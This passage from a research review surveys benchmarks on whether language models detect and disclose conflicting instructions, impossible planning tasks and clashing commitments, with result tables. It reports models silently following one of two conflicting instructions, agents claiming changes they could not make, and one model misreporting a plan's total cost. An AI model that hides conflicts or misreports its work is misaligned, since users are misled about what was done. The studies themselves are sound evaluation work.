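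Of the blended answers, 35% leaned towards one role. The researchers checked this for the analyst and explainer roles by counting digits, which didn't require a judge. Models with only the analyst's role wrote between 12 and 19 digits per 100 words, and those with only the explainer's role wrote fewer than three. Models with both roles wrote far fewer digits than those with only the analyst's role. A user reading such an answer couldn't tell that the model had been told to report every figure.

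When faced with the conflict, models answered from each role in turn more often if the prompt described the roles separately, and took one side more often if it listed the traits without naming the roles. These changes were about nine times as large as those from ordinary rephrasing, but how far the answers leaned to one side on average changed much less.

Some of the silence may be reasonable, because a model has a conflict to disclose only when its roles clash in the particular task. When someone asks for a soup recipe, for example, it can be both helpful and cautious. For the same reason, some of the 28% of direct answers that didn't acknowledge a conflict may have been right.

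### Requirements that contradict each other

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using requirements that no answer could satisfy together. In one example, the user asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later says it must have at least ten.

The researchers began with 100 simple instructions for tasks such as writing emails, stories and plans. GPT-4o added requirements about content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. It then wrote new requirements, each contradicting one already in the instruction. Two people corrected the results and a third reviewed them. They revised vague cases, such as asking for 150 to 200 words and also for a "brief" email. Adding one contradictory requirement at a time to the end of an instruction produced 864 instructions, each with a single conflict.

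In the first test, the researchers mixed the conflicting instructions with the original ones and asked models whether each instruction contained a conflict. They then calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of conflicts a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

| Model | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% |
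| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9% |

He and colleagues compare these scores with random guessing, which would score 49.4%. A program that reported a conflict every time would get an average score of about 66%, because it would find every conflict and about half of its reports would be correct. The scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B are therefore little evidence that these models can tell the two kinds of instruction apart.

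In the second test, the researchers gave models the conflicting instructions to carry out. When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the user about conflicts more often than the other five models tested, but in only 45% of cases. It asked what the user wanted in 36% of cases, and in another 9% it resolved the conflict itself and said so.

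Some models acknowledged problems more often when there were more conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and 64% of cases with five or six. Qwen2.5-32B mostly didn't mention conflicts, but when asked directly, it recognised them in nearly every instruction that contained more than two. Because both tests used the same kind of instruction, this is strong evidence that the model fails to report conflicts it can recognise. It doesn't show whether the model noticed the conflicts while it was writing.

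The obvious remedy is to tell the model to look for conflicts and ask about them. The study tested this on four models, using instructions with one conflict and instructions with none.

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the extra prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with the prompt | Asked about a nonexistent conflict, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
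| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

Without the prompt, none of the models raised a false alarm. With it, they raised many, like Bratman and colleagues' clogged filter. If one instruction in ten contained a conflict, GPT-4o would ask about 96 real conflicts and 360 imaginary ones in 1,000 instructions, and users might soon stop reading its questions. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at catching conflicts without raising so many false alarms.

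### Instructions from different sources

Agents also receive instructions from several sources. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested conflicts among instructions from an operator, a configuration file, a user, a software tool and a note saved from an earlier session. In one scenario, the instructions called for the same data fields in five different styles of capitalisation and punctuation. They collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 models with public weights and between 0.6 billion and 122 billion parameters. When two instructions conflicted and the model followed one of them, it flagged the conflict or hedged at most 2.92% of the time.

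That figure excludes replies that followed neither instruction, such as those in which the model stopped to ask a question. The researchers searched for disclosures using keyword patterns, which can miss unusual wording. Even so, the result suggests that these models seldom mention a conflict once they have chosen which instruction to follow.

A user can't easily predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. In *ConInstruct*, models were more likely to follow a requirement that came later in the instruction. But Laddha and colleagues found that when two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results may be right.

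### Tasks that have no solution

Tests with impossible tasks are closer to planning, because the model has to work out that no sequence of steps will succeed. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave models 50 planning tasks in ordinary language, ten of them unsolvable. They made those ten by slightly changing solvable tasks, for instance by removing the only truck in a package's destination city. They checked whether each plan worked using a PDDL description that the models couldn't see.

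The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite with six prompting methods. They also ran each model as an agent that acted one step at a time, using three agent designs. Every version could declare a task unsolvable.

The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. Of the 22 successes by models that wrote a whole plan at once, 13 came from a single task, in which a robot could never pick anything up. Being good at planning didn't help much. The best combination of model and prompt solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks but recognised only three of the ten unsolvable ones. One agent design that used a second call to the same model to criticise each proposed action recognised none of the unsolvable tasks.

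In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, the models wrongly claimed that a task was impossible just once. They clearly weren't claiming impossibility at random, but they nearly always tried to produce a plan. The instructions told them how to report an unsolvable task, so reluctance to interrupt the user is unlikely to explain the failures. In most of them, the models probably didn't recognize that the task was unsolvable.

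The researchers chose older models that don't reason at length before answering. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) included newer models. Its test has 1,000 everyday planning problems in Bangla, 256 of them impossible, often by a small margin. In one, a student needs ten minutes to print her admission card at a shop that opens at 8:00, then 25 minutes to travel to an exam. She can get there in time if the gate closes at 8:45 but not at 8:30.

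A model must return either the one correct plan or "infeasible". Always answering "infeasible" would score 25.6%, and seven of the 11 configurations scored lower than that. The table shows this baseline and six of the configurations. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Configuration | Overall score | Impossible problems recognised | Possible problems called impossible |
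|---|---|---|---|
| Always "infeasible" | 25.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.7% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85.1% | 92.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking | 80.3% | 90.2% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no thinking | 30.9% | 64.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no thinking | 19.6% | 39.5% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 6.2% | 4.0% |

The baseline repeats one word without reading the problems, so it can't distinguish an impossible problem from a possible one. If it scores higher than a model, that doesn't mean it is better at noticing conflicts. Not all the low scores were due to bad planning, since Gemma 3 12B gave its answer in the wrong format 70.3% of the time.

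The baseline also shows why the share of impossible problems a model recognises means little by itself. Masud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on correct answers and tested it on 166 other problems. Training had mostly taught it to say "infeasible", so it recognised 95.2% of the impossible problems but also called 89.5% of the possible ones impossible.

The same Qwen3.5-27B model recognised more of the impossible problems when it reasoned first, and rejected far fewer of the possible ones. GPT-6.1 Sol missed only one impossible problem. It proposed a plan that cost one taka more than the budget of 61,799 taka, and reported the total as 60,300. So current models do not all fail to recognise conflicts of this kind.

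Harder problems reduced the models' ability to plan more than their ability to recognise impossibility. GPT-6 Luna found the correct plan for 96% of the easy solvable problems and 69% of the hard ones, while GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 100% of the easy impossible problems and 99% of the hard ones. Masud and colleagues conclude that constructing a plan is harder than recognising that none exists. The scoring may account for part of this difference, because a model can guess "infeasible" correctly but has to match a plan exactly.

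Models can also drop a requirement when they could have met all of them. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) adds requirements to planning problems, such as keeping a certain door locked throughout. Every problem still has a solution, so the test doesn't measure whether models notice when requirements can't all be met. OpenAI's o3 had to find the shortest valid plan for moving blocks.

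| Requirements | Shortest plan found by o3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 10 | 0% |

With ten requirements, most models usually failed to find a plan that worked, even a longer one. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 reached its goal but ignored a requirement to put a box in a particular room. When a user gives a model many requirements, a plan the model presents confidently may therefore not meet them all. The models in this study are from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. GPT-6.1 Sol made only 13 errors on BANGLAPLAN, where 400 of the problems involve more than 20 constraints and relevant facts.

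BANGLAPLAN and the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues give the model instructions for reporting an impossible task, so they measure recognition better than disclosure. Tests with phone apps are closer to ordinary use. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) includes requests that an agent can't carry out, such as switching an app to a black theme that it doesn't offer. The agent passes if it contacts the user and gives the right reason, and fails if it claims to have made the change. This conflict is factual, because the agent has to look at the app's settings to discover it. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) uses instructions that contradict themselves, such as tapping "Delete" in order to save a file, so an agent can find the problem without looking at the screen.

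### Instructions and adopted plans

A model that receives two conflicting instructions doesn't necessarily have conflicting intentions. If it follows one and silently ignores the other, it may have adopted only one plan, which may be consistent. The user is still worse off, because she thinks the model is doing both. Most of these experiments are therefore evidence about honesty towards users, and only indirect evidence about whether a model notices conflicts among its own plans.

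A promise is better evidence of a commitment. *Empty Commitments* (2026) uses simulated tools to test whether agents promise things they can't deliver. It checks only that the agent made the kind of tool call the promise needs, so an agent could promise to book a table for Friday, book one for Thursday and still pass. Each test is a single exchange, so it also can't reveal a conflict between promises made on different days.

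A model's promises, like its stated beliefs, may not guide what it does. Direct questions are also limited as evidence, because a model that says two demands conflict may be making the inference for the first time. Its answer therefore doesn't show that it was aware of the conflict earlier. This matters for accounts such as Worsnip's, which give a central role to the agent's awareness of its attitudes.

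Few studies have examined whether long-running agents notice conflicts among their own earlier commitments, but some have described related failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that agents on long tasks lose track of earlier decisions or drift from their goals. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) finds that agents go wrong because they neither check nor revise their earlier assumptions. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), no previous benchmark had measured whether models can locate failures in long, realistic records of agents' work.

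In the nearest experiment, *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), Ma, Yan and colleagues had models narrate interactive stories based on 100 films. Each story came with fixed commitments, such as keeping the player's character undercover until a certain event. As the story developed, another model recorded new facts, such as a locked door. A simulated player then tried to disrupt the plot, for instance by rushing ahead to a later scene. The story ended as soon as the model checking the narration confirmed that the narrator had contradicted an established fact, broken a commitment or ignored what the player did.

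The best narrator, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without such a failure in 42% of stories. The most common failure was contradicting an established fact, which happened in 40% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. The narrator had often established the fact itself, so it was contradicting its own earlier statements. But these facts, such as "the door is locked", are claims about a story rather than intentions to act. The players were also deliberately difficult, and Ma and colleagues did not measure whether narrators noticed their contradictions.

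A more direct test could give a model the lecture agent's errands on separate days, along with the travel times. The tester would record which errands the model agreed to and use the negative-cycle test to find when those commitments began to conflict. If the model did not report the conflict at that point, the tester could make two copies of the conversation, then ask the model in one whether all its commitments fit together and give it the next task in the other. Repeating the test with a 13:05 deadline, which removes the conflict, would show whether the model raises false alarms.
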